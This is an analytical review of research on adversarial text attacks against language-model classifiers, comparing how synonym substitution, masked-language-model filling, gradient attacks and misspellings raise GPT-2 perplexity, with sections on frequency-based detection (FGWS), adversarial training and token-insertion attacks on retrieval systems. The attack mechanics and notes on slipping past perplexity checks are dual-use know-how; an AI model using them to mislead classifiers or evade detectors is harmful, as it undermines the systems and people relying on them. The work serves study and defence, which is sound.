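By the estimated medians on SST-2, the two attacks that misspell words raise the perplexity of a typical sentence about fourfold, while the three that only substitute words roughly double it. The means don't separate the two groups, since DeepWordBug, which misspells words, has a factor of 2.7, lower than the 2.9 of the genetic attack, which substitutes them. On IMDB there is no such clear division.

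### Selected texts and an uncertain scoring model

The comparison includes only successful attacks. Of 30,000 possible attempts, 20,981 succeeded, so about 30% of the possible pairs are missing, either because the classifier had already mislabelled the original or because the attack failed. The missing pairs are unevenly spread across the attacks. Ge and colleagues describe the success rates of DeepWordBug and the particle swarm as unsatisfactory, and left both out of their later experiments with a defence. The particle swarm's SST-2 originals have mean perplexities of 340 to 353, compared with 302 to 324 for the other four attacks, so it evidently succeeded on a somewhat different set of sentences. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking the attacks, but it is better evidence for the direction of the change in perplexity, because each adversarial text is still compared with its own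 original.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-2 Ge and colleagues used to measure perplexity. They describe a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but their footnote links to the one Hugging Face distributes as "gpt2", which is the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters. The 1.5-billion version is named "gpt2-xl". The smallest version probably produced the figures, because that is the one the linked name loads. The choice of version affects the absolute values but is unlikely to reverse a difference that appears in all 30 comparisons.

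### No control with random synonyms

A more serious gap in the design is that Ge and colleagues had no control texts with random words replaced by synonyms. They compared only untouched and attacked texts, so their data can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of any clumsy editing.

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, included a control that replaced words with random WordNet synonyms. Ge and colleagues modelled their test on this study, which measured how often words occur in the training data instead of how predictable they are. On IMDB reviews, PWWS's replacements were about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced (the average natural logarithm of word frequency fell from 6.9 to 4.4), the genetic attack's were 16 times rarer (6.5 to 3.7), and the random synonyms were 67 times rarer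 (7.6 to 3.4). The random synonyms also caused the largest drop on SST-2.

Some of this difference arises because the random method picks more common words to replace. But if rarer words tend to be less predictable, a control text with the same number of random synonyms might well have a perplexity at least as high as the adversarial text's. In that case, the rise that Ge and colleagues measured may come from synonym replacement in general, and the attacker's choices may add little to it.

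### Automatic and human scores from 2019

Zang and colleagues used perplexity as one of several checks on the quality of their particle-swarm attack. They sampled 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of SST-2, IMDB and SNLI. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks edited only the second sentence. The researchers measured perplexity with GPT-2 and used LanguageTool to count grammatical errors before and after each attack.

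| Victim | Attack | Perplexity, IMDB | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, SNLI | Added errors, IMDB | Added errors, SST-2 | Added errors, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Genetic | 124 | 320 | 235 | 5.5% | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 115 | 317 | 311 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 21.4% |
| BiLSTM | Particle swarm | 89 | 277 | 222 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| BERT | Genetic | 106 | 314 | 226 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
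| BERT | PWWS | 99 | 316 | 285 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 11.7% |
| BERT | Particle swarm | 91 | 290 | 223 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Of the three attacks, the particle swarm produced texts with the lowest perplexity in every column. Its advantage is less consistent in an appendix that covers all 18 combinations of three candidate sets, three search methods and two victim models. Against BERT on SST-2, a greedy search with embedding neighbours produced texts with a perplexity of 276, compared with 290 for the particle swarm. However, the greedy search succeeded on only 56% of the sentences, compared with the particle swarm's 91%, and the sentences it could attack may have been easier.

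Neither the main results nor the appendix gives the perplexity of the original texts, so the study can rank attacks by perplexity but can't show how much any of them raised it.

Zang and colleagues also had three workers label each of 200 adversarial SST-2 sentences per attack as positive or negative, and used the majority label to decide whether the attack was valid. The workers also rated each sentence's naturalness as 1 (machine generated), 2 (not sure) or 3 (human written).

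| Text | Valid, BiLSTM | Naturalness, BiLSTM | Valid, BERT | Naturalness, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 65.5% | 2.21 | 74.5% | 2.17 |
| PWWS | 72.0% | 2.19 | 66.5% | 2.17 |
| Particle swarm | 70.5% | 2.21 | 72.0% | 2.18 |

The unedited sentences scored 90.0% for validity and 2.30 for naturalness. Every attack lowered validity significantly. None lowered naturalness significantly, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.15. That result is weak evidence that readers find adversarial sentences as natural as originals, since all six naturalness scores are below 2.30 and a three-point scale is coarse. Even the human-written sentences averaged closer to "not sure" than to "human written". The attacks did not differ significantly from each other on either measure.

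Against BERT on SST-2, Zang and colleagues' adversarial texts have perplexities of 290 to 316, while Ge and colleagues' original texts have perplexities of 316 to 353. On IMDB, the ranges are 91 to 106 for the adversarial texts and 86 to 93 for the originals. The adversarial texts in one study look about as predictable as the original texts in the other. This is puzzling, but the number of words each attack changed partly explains it.

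### Perplexity and the modification rate

If every changed word adds about the same surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity should rise linearly with the modification rate. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) allows a good check. It studies hard-label attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label and no probabilities. It compares its own attack, also called LBA, with four older ones on MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews averaging 20 words.

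All five attacks begin by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then use the remaining queries to find a version closer to the original, for instance by putting original words back, so more queries mean fewer changed words. Because the attacks share this first step, they succeed on the same texts, and selection doesn't distort the comparison between them. Here are the modification rates and perplexities for the attacks on BERT.

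| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 31.0%, 428 | 27.2%, 371 | 24.1%, 331 |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6%, 304 | 16.9%, 243 | 15.8%, 225 |
| LeapAttack | 23.6%, 325 | 17.0%, 234 | 14.7%, 217 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2%, 344 | 16.2%, 229 | 14.4%, 208 |
| LBA | 14.0%, 209 | 12.4%, 207 | 12.1%, 194 |

When HQA-Attack's modification rate falls from 25% to 14%, the perplexity of its adversarial texts falls from 344 to 208. The natural logarithm of perplexity drops by 0.50 as the modification rate drops by 10.7 percentage points, which is 4.7 nats per changed word. The same calculation gives 3.7 nats on news stories, 4.9 on Yelp reviews and 4.2 on IMDB.

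A straight line through the 12 results of the four older attacks fits them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996:

ln(perplexity) ≈ 4.73 + 4.4 × modification rate.

The line predicts perplexities of 210, 196 and 193 for LBA, which was not used in the fit, and the measured values are 209, 207 and 194. LBA's texts have lower perplexity than those of the other methods almost entirely because it changes fewer words. At a modification rate of zero, the line gives a perplexity of 113, a rough estimate for the originals. Guo and colleagues compute the perplexity of each original as part of their search but do not publish an average.

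The same pattern holds when the victim is a large language model used as a classifier: the harder the model is to mislead, the more words the attacker has to change and the higher the perplexity of the resulting text. With 50 queries on MR, LBA had to change 11% of the words to mislead Vicuna, 15% for LLaMA 2 and 20% for GPT-4o, and the perplexities were 207, 243 and 308, respectively.

Many newer studies report the modification rate but not perplexity. The genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* changed 20.7% of the words in MR sentences to mislead BERT, and BAE changed 13.7%. If each changed word raised surprisal as much as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the perplexities would be about 280 and 207. These figures are guesses, because the increase per changed word depends on the candidate words.

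### When the cost per word changes

Guo and colleagues' tuning experiments show that the modification rate doesn't determine perplexity. LBA scores each candidate text partly on similarity to the original and partly on fluency, which includes its perplexity under GPT-2. (The published formula would reward high perplexity, presumably because of a misprint.) LBA changed 15.5% of the words and reached a perplexity of 189 with more weight on fluency, compared with 13.7% and 252 with more weight on similarity.

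The difference is larger when the candidates come from a different source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which hides a word and uses a language model similar to BERT to fill the gap based on the surrounding words. They compared it with BERT-Attack and with TextFooler, which takes replacements from an embedding, and measured the perplexity of the texts with the small GPT-2 model. Unlike Zang and colleagues, they published the perplexity of the originals, which was 62.8 for the news stories in the next table. The last column divides the rise in log perplexity by the modification rate.

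| Attack | Modification rate | Perplexity | Nats per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 23.3% | 331 | 7.1 |
| TextFooler with a GPT-2 filter | 21.9% | 145 | 3.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 91 | 4.6 |
| CLARE | 6.1% | 86 | 5.2 |
| CLARE without its language-model threshold | 6.8% | 163 | 14.0 |

The GPT-2 filter discards TextFooler's candidates that fit the sentence badly. It halved the perplexity increase per changed word and barely changed the modification rate, but the success rate fell from 56% to 23%. CLARE normally accepts a word only if its language model assigns it a high enough probability in the gap. Without that threshold, perplexity nearly doubled while the modification rate stayed about the same. BERT-Attack and CLARE owe much of their low perplexity to changing few words, since each of their changes raises perplexity somewhat more than a change by the filtered TextFooler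 does.

The per-word figures are approximate because they come from arithmetic means, and because the published figure for the originals appears to cover all the inputs, while the adversarial figures cover only the successful attacks. This mismatch seems to have distorted the result on DBpedia, a set of short encyclopedia entries, where the originals had a perplexity of 137 and CLARE's adversarial texts had 53. Changing 7% of the words can hardly have made the entries that much more predictable. More likely, the attack failed on many of the least predictable entries, so the two averages cover different sets of texts.

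### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zang and colleagues did not report the perplexity of their original texts, but it can be estimated from the increase of 4.4 nats per changed word. On SST-2, their three attacks on BERT changed 8% to 10% of the words. That would raise perplexity by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, so originals of about 200 to 220 would account for the adversarial figures of 290 to 316. On IMDB, the attacks changed 4% to 7% of the words, and the same calculation gives about 77 to 81 for the originals, close to Ge and colleagues' 86 to 93. Zang and colleagues' attacked reviews are similar in perplexity to Ge and colleagues' originals mainly because the attacks changed so few words.

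Text length is a likely reason for the remaining difference on SST-2, between about 200 and 316. Zang and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 10 words, while Ge and colleagues mention no such limit. A fragment of three or four words can have a perplexity in the thousands, and a few of these raise the mean. Ge and colleagues' standard deviations of about 600 fit this explanation. The two teams may also have used different versions of GPT-2 or different scripts.

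Zang and colleagues exclude adversarial texts with more than 25% of their words modified, which removes the least predictable ones. Ge and colleagues publish no modification rates, but they write that attacks generally change around 20% of the words on average. At 4.4 nats per changed word, this would raise perplexity by a factor of 2.4, near the top of the range of 1.8 to 2.5 estimated above for the three word-level attacks on SST-2.

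Absolute perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. SST-2 and MR sentences come from the same collection of film reviews, but the originals have a perplexity of about 316 in Ge and colleagues' study, perhaps 200 in Zang and colleagues', perhaps 113 in Guo and colleagues' and 99.5 in the CLARE study. Adversarial texts with a perplexity of 200 would therefore score well below the originals in Ge and colleagues' study but about twice as high as those in the CLARE study.

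### Attacks on retrieval systems in 2026

*Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack on retrieval systems, which search a collection for documents relevant to a query. The attack inserts a short run of tokens into a document. In experiments on four collections of about 50,000 documents each, every attacked document had a higher perplexity than its original, as in most of Ge and colleagues' pairs. But none exceeded the highest perplexity in its collection, and most ranked outside the top 100. The inserted run is short, so the rest of the document dilutes its effect on perplexity.

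Attackers can also have a language model write the whole document, which leaves no original text to compare it with. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) instead compares such documents with ordinary passages, using a Llama 2 model to measure perplexity. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the adversarial documents had a mean perplexity of 13.1, and the ordinary passages 13.3. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the adversarial documents scored 11.4 and the ordinary passages 20.1, so the adversarial documents were more predictable.

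## Why word substitutions make a text less predictable

In the comparisons above, each word that an attacker changed added roughly four to seven nats of surprisal. At 4.4 nats, one substitution makes the whole text about 80 times less probable. The explanation has four premises:

1. The author's own word is usually likelier in its context than a near-synonym.
2. A substitute also makes the words after it harder to predict.
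3. Attackers take their candidates from synonym lists that ignore the sentence.
4. The search keeps the candidate that hurts the classifier most, and classifiers do worse on rare word sequences, so the search favours improbable words.

The evidence is fairly good for all of these except the last, which seems to hold for some classifiers and not for others.

### The author's word and its synonym

Suppose that exactly two words would do at some point in a text. A share q of authors would use the more popular one, and the rest would use the other. Suppose also that the scoring model's probabilities match these shares. If the author used the popular word, swapping it adds ln(q / (1 − q)) nats. If the author used the other word, the swap removes the same amount. On average the swap therefore adds

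(2q − 1) × ln(q / (1 − q))

nats, which is never negative.

| Share of authors using the popular word | Average added surprisal | Swaps that make the text more predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 nats | 40% |
| 80% | 0.83 nats | 20% |
| 90% | 1.76 nats | 10% |
| 99% | 4.50 nats | 1% |

Word substitutions make a text less predictable on average, though individual swaps can make it more predictable. An average increase of 4.4 nats in surprisal corresponds to a share of about 98.9%. In this simple model, an author would have chosen the attackers' substitutes about once in 90 times, far less often than the originals.

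The argument depends on substitutes not being chosen for their high probability. Authors don't always write the most probable word, so a program that replaced every unusual word with the one the scoring model rates most probable would lower the perplexity of almost any text.

### The words after the substitute

As in the four-token example, an edit changes the surprisal of later tokens as well as that of the substitute. TextFooler, the attack that uses embedding neighbours, turned a passage beginning "Let me try it" into "Authorisation me attempting it". "Authorisation" is an odd way to start a sentence. The next word, "me", is an ordinary continuation of "Let" but very improbable after "Authorisation", so its surprisal rises too, although the attack didn't change it.

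One formula covers both effects. Write p(w | rest) for the probability that the word w fills a gap, given all the words on both sides of it. The probability of the whole text is p(rest) × p(w | rest), and p(rest) doesn't depend on which word fills the gap. If the original word w and the substitute w' are single tokens, the added surprisal is therefore

S(x*) − S(x) = ln p(w | rest) − ln p(w' | rest).

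A swap's total effect on how predictable the text is depends only on how well the original word and its replacement fit the gap, given the words on both sides. This matters for attacks that use BERT, because BERT is trained to predict missing words from the words around them.

A substitution can also make later words easier to predict. When the genetic attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", the second "horrific" probably had lower surprisal than the first because the word had just appeared. Published perplexities cover whole texts, so they don't show how much of the added surprisal comes from the substitute and how much from the words after it.

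### Candidates that ignore the sentence

WordNet, HowNet and embeddings each give a word the same list of related words whatever sentence it appears in, so a substitute may not fit its context. Mozes and colleagues ran PWWS on "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack produced "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled negative with 56.3% confidence. The substitutes share a sense with the originals, since a smart remark can be impertinent and a sweet smell is an odour, but neither sense suits a comedy. The attack also left "a" before "impertinent", where grammar requires "an".

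*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four common substitution methods and found that a large fraction of their substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning of the sentence. It attributes some of these failures to attacks that use WordNet without distinguishing between a word's senses. Attackers often add filters that compare word or sentence embeddings, but these let many of the bad substitutes through.

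Embedding neighbours have similar problems. Zang and colleagues list "shoemaker" among the embedding substitutes for "pie" in "pie dish", presumably because a cobbler is both a fruit dessert and someone who mends shoes. In a news story, TextFooler changed "deliver live television" to "doing viva television". Zang and colleagues adjust the endings of their HowNet substitutes to fit the sentence, but their rule allows a swap even when the sentence uses a sense that the two words don't share.

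Some recent attacks still use these lists. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as context-aware, but the implementation looks up synonyms in WordNet. The attack's objective includes a term meant to preserve readability, but this term measures the distance between the embeddings of the original and edited texts, which is closer to a measure of meaning than of predictability. GAversary, the genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, draws its replacements from GloVe neighbours.

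### What a language model changes

If word substitutions raise perplexity largely because they ignore the rest of the sentence, attacks that use a language model should raise it less. The CLARE study is a good test of this because it ran several attacks on the same inputs and published the originals' perplexity. Its results on news stories, described earlier, hold on three other datasets: Yelp reviews, MNLI (sentence pairs, like SNLI) and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them). The last column again shows the rise in log perplexity divided by the modification rate.

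| Text | Yelp | MNLI | QNLI | Nats per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.5 | 60.9 | 46.0 | |
| TextFooler | 163 | 162 | 164 | 7.0 to 7.5 |
| TextFooler with a GPT-2 filter | 90 | 92 | 85 | 3.2 to 3.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 91 | 87 | 87 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| CLARE | 84 | 83 | 77 | 4.1 to 4.7 |

The GPT-2 filter halves the perplexity added by each changed word, so roughly half of the increase under TextFooler comes from candidates that don't fit the sentence. With the filter, however, the success rate fell from 77% to 34% on Yelp and by almost half on the other two datasets. Some of the improvement may arise because the texts on which the attack still succeeded were ones with well-fitting synonyms. The comparison also favors the filter because Li and colleagues used the small GPT-2 both to filter candidates and to score the results.

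Every attack in the table produces text with higher perplexity than the original. Even when BERT or a similar model proposes the substitutes, each change adds more than four nats of surprisal.

### Why a language-model term leaves a gap

These attacks usually use the language model only to filter out unacceptable words. The attack then selects from the remaining words based on the classifier's output.

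The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, for example, uses a language model to keep the best four of up to eight neighbours. In the settings listed by *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements published attacks, the option to compare candidates with the original text is switched off. The candidates are compared only with each other, so if all eight fit badly, four bad ones remain. If a word has four or fewer neighbours within the distance limit, the filter removes nothing.

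Looser limits also make attacks succeed more often, so attackers have a reason to keep them loose. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's limits on embedding distance and language-model score, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%.

BERT-Attack and BAE use the language model earlier, to generate the candidate words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word in place while BERT predicts replacements. The paper gives the example "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", "dog" would be just as fluent, but leaving "cat" visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. The attack takes BERT's K most likely words and, for sentiment classification, removes antonyms. If a candidate changes the predicted label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it inserts the one that most lowers the correct label's score.

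*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word it will replace and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. It discards those with the wrong part of speech and those that bring the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8 on an automatic measure. If any of the remaining words change the classifier's label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it uses the one that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label and moves on to the next position.

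Both attacks treat the fiftieth most likely word the same as the first once it is on the list. The original word might have a probability of 0.3 in that position, and the fiftieth a probability of 0.001. By the formula above, that swap adds ln(300), or 5.7 nats.

Neither paper measures perplexity, but a study of Charmer, a character-level attack, reports 351 for BAE and 539 for TextFooler on SST-2. One would expect this order from the CLARE study. A word that fits its context can still be a bad substitute. In "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad", which has very low surprisal but reverses the meaning. This may be one reason why human readers often reject the original label for texts from BAE and CLARE.

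At each position, CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two words into one. It considers every new word whose probability under the gap-filling model is above a threshold k, instead of a fixed number of candidates. The resulting text must also be similar enough to the original. CLARE then chooses the word that most lowers the probability of the correct label. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives k as 0.005.

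This threshold limits how much less predictable a replacement can make the text. The original word's probability can't exceed 1 and the new word's can't be below 0.005, so by the gap formula a replacement adds at most −ln 0.005, or 5.3 nats. The measured increase on the four datasets was between 4.1 and 5.2 nats per changed word, just under the limit. The close match may be partly luck, because GPT-2 did the scoring while a small version of RoBERTa filled the gaps, and because insertions and merges don't follow the formula. Still, a threshold of 0.005 is clearly loose, since it admits a word with a probability of only 1 in 200.

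Without the threshold, CLARE's success rate on news stories rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, and the drop in log-probability per changed word, as shown earlier, rose to about 14 nats. Most words in a vocabulary are improbable in any given gap, so a search with no threshold would mostly find improbable words even if it didn't favor them.

GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack, builds the trade-off into a single formula. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, assume that the attacker can see inside the classifier. For each position in the text, the attack stores a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities and feeds the classifier a blend of token embeddings in those proportions, so the input varies smoothly and the attack can adjust the scores by gradient descent. It then draws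 actual texts from the probabilities until one is misclassified. The adjustment minimises

L = margin loss + λ_lm × total surprisal + λ_sim × dissimilarity.

The margin loss is the classifier's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any wrong label, plus a constant κ. The loss is zero once a wrong label leads by κ or more. A left-to-right language model gives the total surprisal, and λ_lm was 1 in the experiments.

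The formula limits the damage to fluency but doesn't remove it. The original text has no dissimilarity to itself, so its L is its margin loss plus its surprisal. The text that minimises L can't have a higher L than that. With λ_lm = 1, it follows that

S(x*) − S(x) ≤ margin loss of the original.

If the classifier favours the correct label by 6 and κ is 5, the attack can add up to 11 nats of surprisal. Adding all 11 would raise the perplexity of a 20-token sentence by 73% and that of a 200-token review by 6%. The attack can add more surprisal when the classifier is more confident. This is only a guide to the trade-off, because gradient descent may not find the true minimum.

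GBDA attacked a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Commission to change its topic label. Without the surprisal penalty, "The European Commission" became "Thecom Commission". With the penalty, it became "The eurozone Union", which consists of real words but is still an unlikely name. Both versions changed the label from world news to business. The study does not report perplexities.

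An attack can close the perplexity gap if it also chooses its words by probability. GLARE, by Chi, Kim and colleagues (2022), hides spans of up to three words. A version of GPT-2 trained to complete gaps then generates possible fillings, and the attack uses the most likely one. On Yelp reviews, the adversarial texts had a mean perplexity of 48.2, compared with 53.4 for the originals, a reversal that the two-word argument allows for.

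However, GLARE changed 57% of the words in those reviews, so it was closer to rewriting them than to substituting a few synonyms. Perplexity was also scored with the small GPT-2, which favours text from another GPT-2. On news stories, perplexity rose from 38.0 to 63.9 with 70% of the words changed. These figures need some caution because, in the published Yelp results for a single-word version of GLARE, every number except the success rate is identical to TextFooler's, probably by mistake.

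### Does the search prefer rare words?

A search that picks words by how much they harm the target model's predictions could raise perplexity further if the most harmful words tend to be improbable. Researchers have mostly tested this with word frequency, which is easier to measure than probability in context.

Mozes and colleagues found that the substitutes chosen by attacks were rarer than the words they replaced. On IMDB reviews with RoBERTa as the victim model, the difference in log frequency had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.0 for PWWS and 1.3 for the genetic attack. On SST-2, the values were 0.9 and 1.2. All four are large by the usual convention. Much of the difference on SST-2 comes from substitutes that never occur in the training data, and without them d falls to 0.4 for both attacks.

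Random WordNet synonyms had even larger effect sizes, 1.6 on IMDB and 1.4 on SST-2. The study also included an intermediate attack that picks positions at random, as the random method does, but inserts the synonym that most changes the classifier's confidence at each one. Comparing it with random synonyms isolates the effect of choosing synonyms by their impact on the classifier. The table gives the results on IMDB, where the replaced words had a mean log frequency of 7.6 in every case.

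| Classifier | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, random synonyms | Accuracy, most harmful synonyms | Log frequency, random | Log frequency, most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86.0% | 73.0% | 14.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LSTM | 83.1% | 64.7% | 3.2% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.4% | 87.3% | 41.5% | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Choosing the most harmful synonyms instead of random ones greatly lowered accuracy but had only a small effect on word frequency. The most harmful synonyms were about half as common as random ones for the LSTM and slightly more common for RoBERTa. Most of the drop in frequency therefore comes from using a synonym at all, since nearly any synonym of a common word is rarer than the word. Rarity alone also does limited harm to a strong classifier. Random synonyms were far rarer than the words they replaced, but they lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about six points.

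Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, which made the attacks much less successful. They attribute the drop to the small number of candidates left, which fits the idea that synonyms are mostly rarer words.

### Detecting attacks by word frequency

The same study turned the frequency difference into a detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). For each text it takes four steps:

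1. Find the words whose frequency in the classifier's training data is below a threshold.
2. For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in GloVe (six for IMDB, eight for SST-2).
3. Replace the word with the most frequent of these, if that is more frequent than the word itself.
4. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text if its confidence in the first label drops by more than a set amount.

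The researchers set FGWS's detection threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. For attacks on RoBERTa using IMDB texts, it caught 76.4% of the PWWS texts and 81.5% of the genetic attack texts, with a false-positive rate of 9.3%. On SST-2 it caught 65.6% and 57.0%, with a false-positive rate of 11.4%. DISP, an earlier detector built from two BERT models, caught fewer of the IMDB texts (66.2% and 70.4%) and did about as well on the SST-2 texts from the genetic attack. With false positives limited to 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 34% and 90% of adversarial texts on IMDB, depending on the attack and the limit.

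The replacements also restore the correct classification of many altered texts. PWWS had cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 41.0%, and FGWS raised it to 75.4%. In the romantic comedy example, FGWS recovered both original words, "smart" and "sweet". It has little effect on unaltered texts, changing accuracy by between −2.9 and +1.0 points.

FGWS flags a text when its label depends on rare words, not merely when it contains them. The method's success shows that the words that mislead the classifier are usually rare, as expected if nearly all substitutes are rare.

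### Rare sequences of words

Single-word frequency does not measure how well neighbouring words fit together. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, counted n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. They ran six word-level attacks, including the genetic attack, PWWS, the particle swarm attack and TextFooler, on 1,000 test texts from IMDB and a news dataset. The attacks targeted a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The n-gram frequency of a text is the average number of times its n-grams occur in the training set. The table shows how this frequency changed between the original and adversarial texts.

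| n | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

The effect looks weaker for longer sequences only because many of them are absent from the training set. In 97% of the cases where frequency did not change, neither the old nor the new sequences occur there. Among the texts whose frequency did change, it fell in 92% for single words, 96% for pairs and 98% for sequences of three or four words.

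One example shows why the frequencies of word pairs reveal more than those of single words. An attack changed "will be impressed by this tired retread" to "will be stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word, with 22 occurrences in the training set against 6 for "impressed". But the two pairs that "impressed" forms with its neighbours occurred once and four times, while the pairs with "stunning" never occurred.

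Random synonyms might lower the counts about as often, so these percentages don't show that attacks select for rare sequences. In a more informative second experiment, Lu and colleagues used random substitutions to make two versions of each IMDB test text, one with lower n-gram frequency and one with higher. A convolutional network did about as well on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, and worse on the lower-frequency ones. Both versions contain random substitutions, so the difference has more to do with frequency than with editing in general. The network is an older type of classifier, though, and Mozes and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is weaker for RoBERTa.

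Lu and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist attacks. The standard method represents each word during training as a weighted blend of its synonyms and shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They shifted the weights towards rarer word pairs instead. On IMDB, average accuracy under attack was 10.7% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the standard method and 69.3% with theirs. Because the two methods performed similarly, the directions in which they shift the weights probably overlap a good deal. Some of the gain may also come simply from training on blends of synonyms, whichever way the weights shift.

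### Frequency and probability in context

Bayes' rule connects these counts to perplexity. Applied to the gap formula, it splits the added surprisal into two parts:

S(x*) − S(x) = [ln p(w) − ln p(w')] + [ln p(rest | w) − ln p(rest | w')].

The first bracket compares how common the two words are overall, and the second compares how well each fits the rest of the text. A frequency count estimates only the first bracket, so it is a proxy for probability in context.

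The brackets can have opposite signs. In the change from "impressed" to "stunning", the first is ln 6 − ln 22, or −1.3 nats, which by itself would make the text more predictable. The second must be positive and is probably much larger, because "be stunning by" is barely grammatical. The signs are reversed in one of CLARE's edits, which changed "the chipmaker" to "Qualcomm" in a sentence that had already named Qualcomm. The name is rare in general but quite likely in that sentence.

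Another weakness of training-set counts is that a word missing from IMDB's 25,000 training reviews may still appear often in the far larger collection of web text used to train GPT-2.

The first bracket can still be roughly estimated, because a difference in natural-log frequency is already in nats. On IMDB with RoBERTa as the victim, the difference averages 2.5 nats for PWWS, 2.8 for the genetic attack and 4.2 for random synonyms. If changing a word adds about 4.4 nats in total, more than half of the increase for PWWS and the genetic attack comes from using rarer words, and the rest from words that fit their surroundings badly. These proportions are rough because they combine measurements from different studies.

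### Any synonym or the attacker's synonym

The frequency results suggest that replacing words with random synonyms would raise perplexity at least as much as an attacker's substitutions do, but neither Mozes and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured the perplexity of their randomly substituted texts.

The hard-label attacks in the *LBA* comparison come closest to a control for choosing synonyms by how much they lower the classifier's confidence, because these attacks never see that confidence. Each word changed by HQA-Attack, a hard-label attack, made the text less predictable by 3.7 nats on news stories and 4.9 on Yelp reviews, compared with about 7 on both for TextFooler, which does choose synonyms this way. That method of choosing could explain the difference of two to three nats, which would support the last premise. But hard-label attacks also spend many of their queries on bringing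 the text closer to the original, which probably favours substitutes that fit better. Scoring random-synonym texts with GPT-2, with the same words changed as in the attacked versions, would separate the two effects.

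## Why misspellings and other character edits raise perplexity

A substituted word raises perplexity because it fits its context badly, whereas a misspelling can raise it even when the intended word fits well. A person who sees "disppointed" still reads "disappointed", but the scoring model receives tokens, not letters, and changing one letter can replace several tokens.

### How a tokenizer breaks a misspelled word

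GPT-2's tokenizer has a fixed list of about 50,000 pieces of text. Byte-pair encoding, described in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025), builds such lists. It starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a body of text into a new piece, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single pieces, while rare words stay in fragments whose boundaries depend on frequency, not meaning. In an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), a tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness".

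The tokenizer applies the same merges to any new text, and a misspelling interrupts the merges that would have built the word. For example, "young" is one token, but with a stray letter it becomes "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg" (*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, 2025). BERT's tokenizer uses a slightly different merging rule, but the effect is similar. In *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro".

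Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much edits to a text change its tokens under five tokenizers. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. With GPT-2's tokenizer, replacing 10% of the characters in a text changed the token sequence by 71% of its length, while deleting 10% of the words changed it by 11%.

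### Where the added surprisal comes from

Suppose a sentence contains "a youneg man". The scoring model receives this as "a", "you", "neg", "man". The pronoun "you" rarely follows "a", so the first piece of the misspelled word has high surprisal. "Neg" rarely follows "you", so the second piece also has high surprisal. The word "man" is very likely after "a young", but here it follows a context that is very rare in the model's training data.

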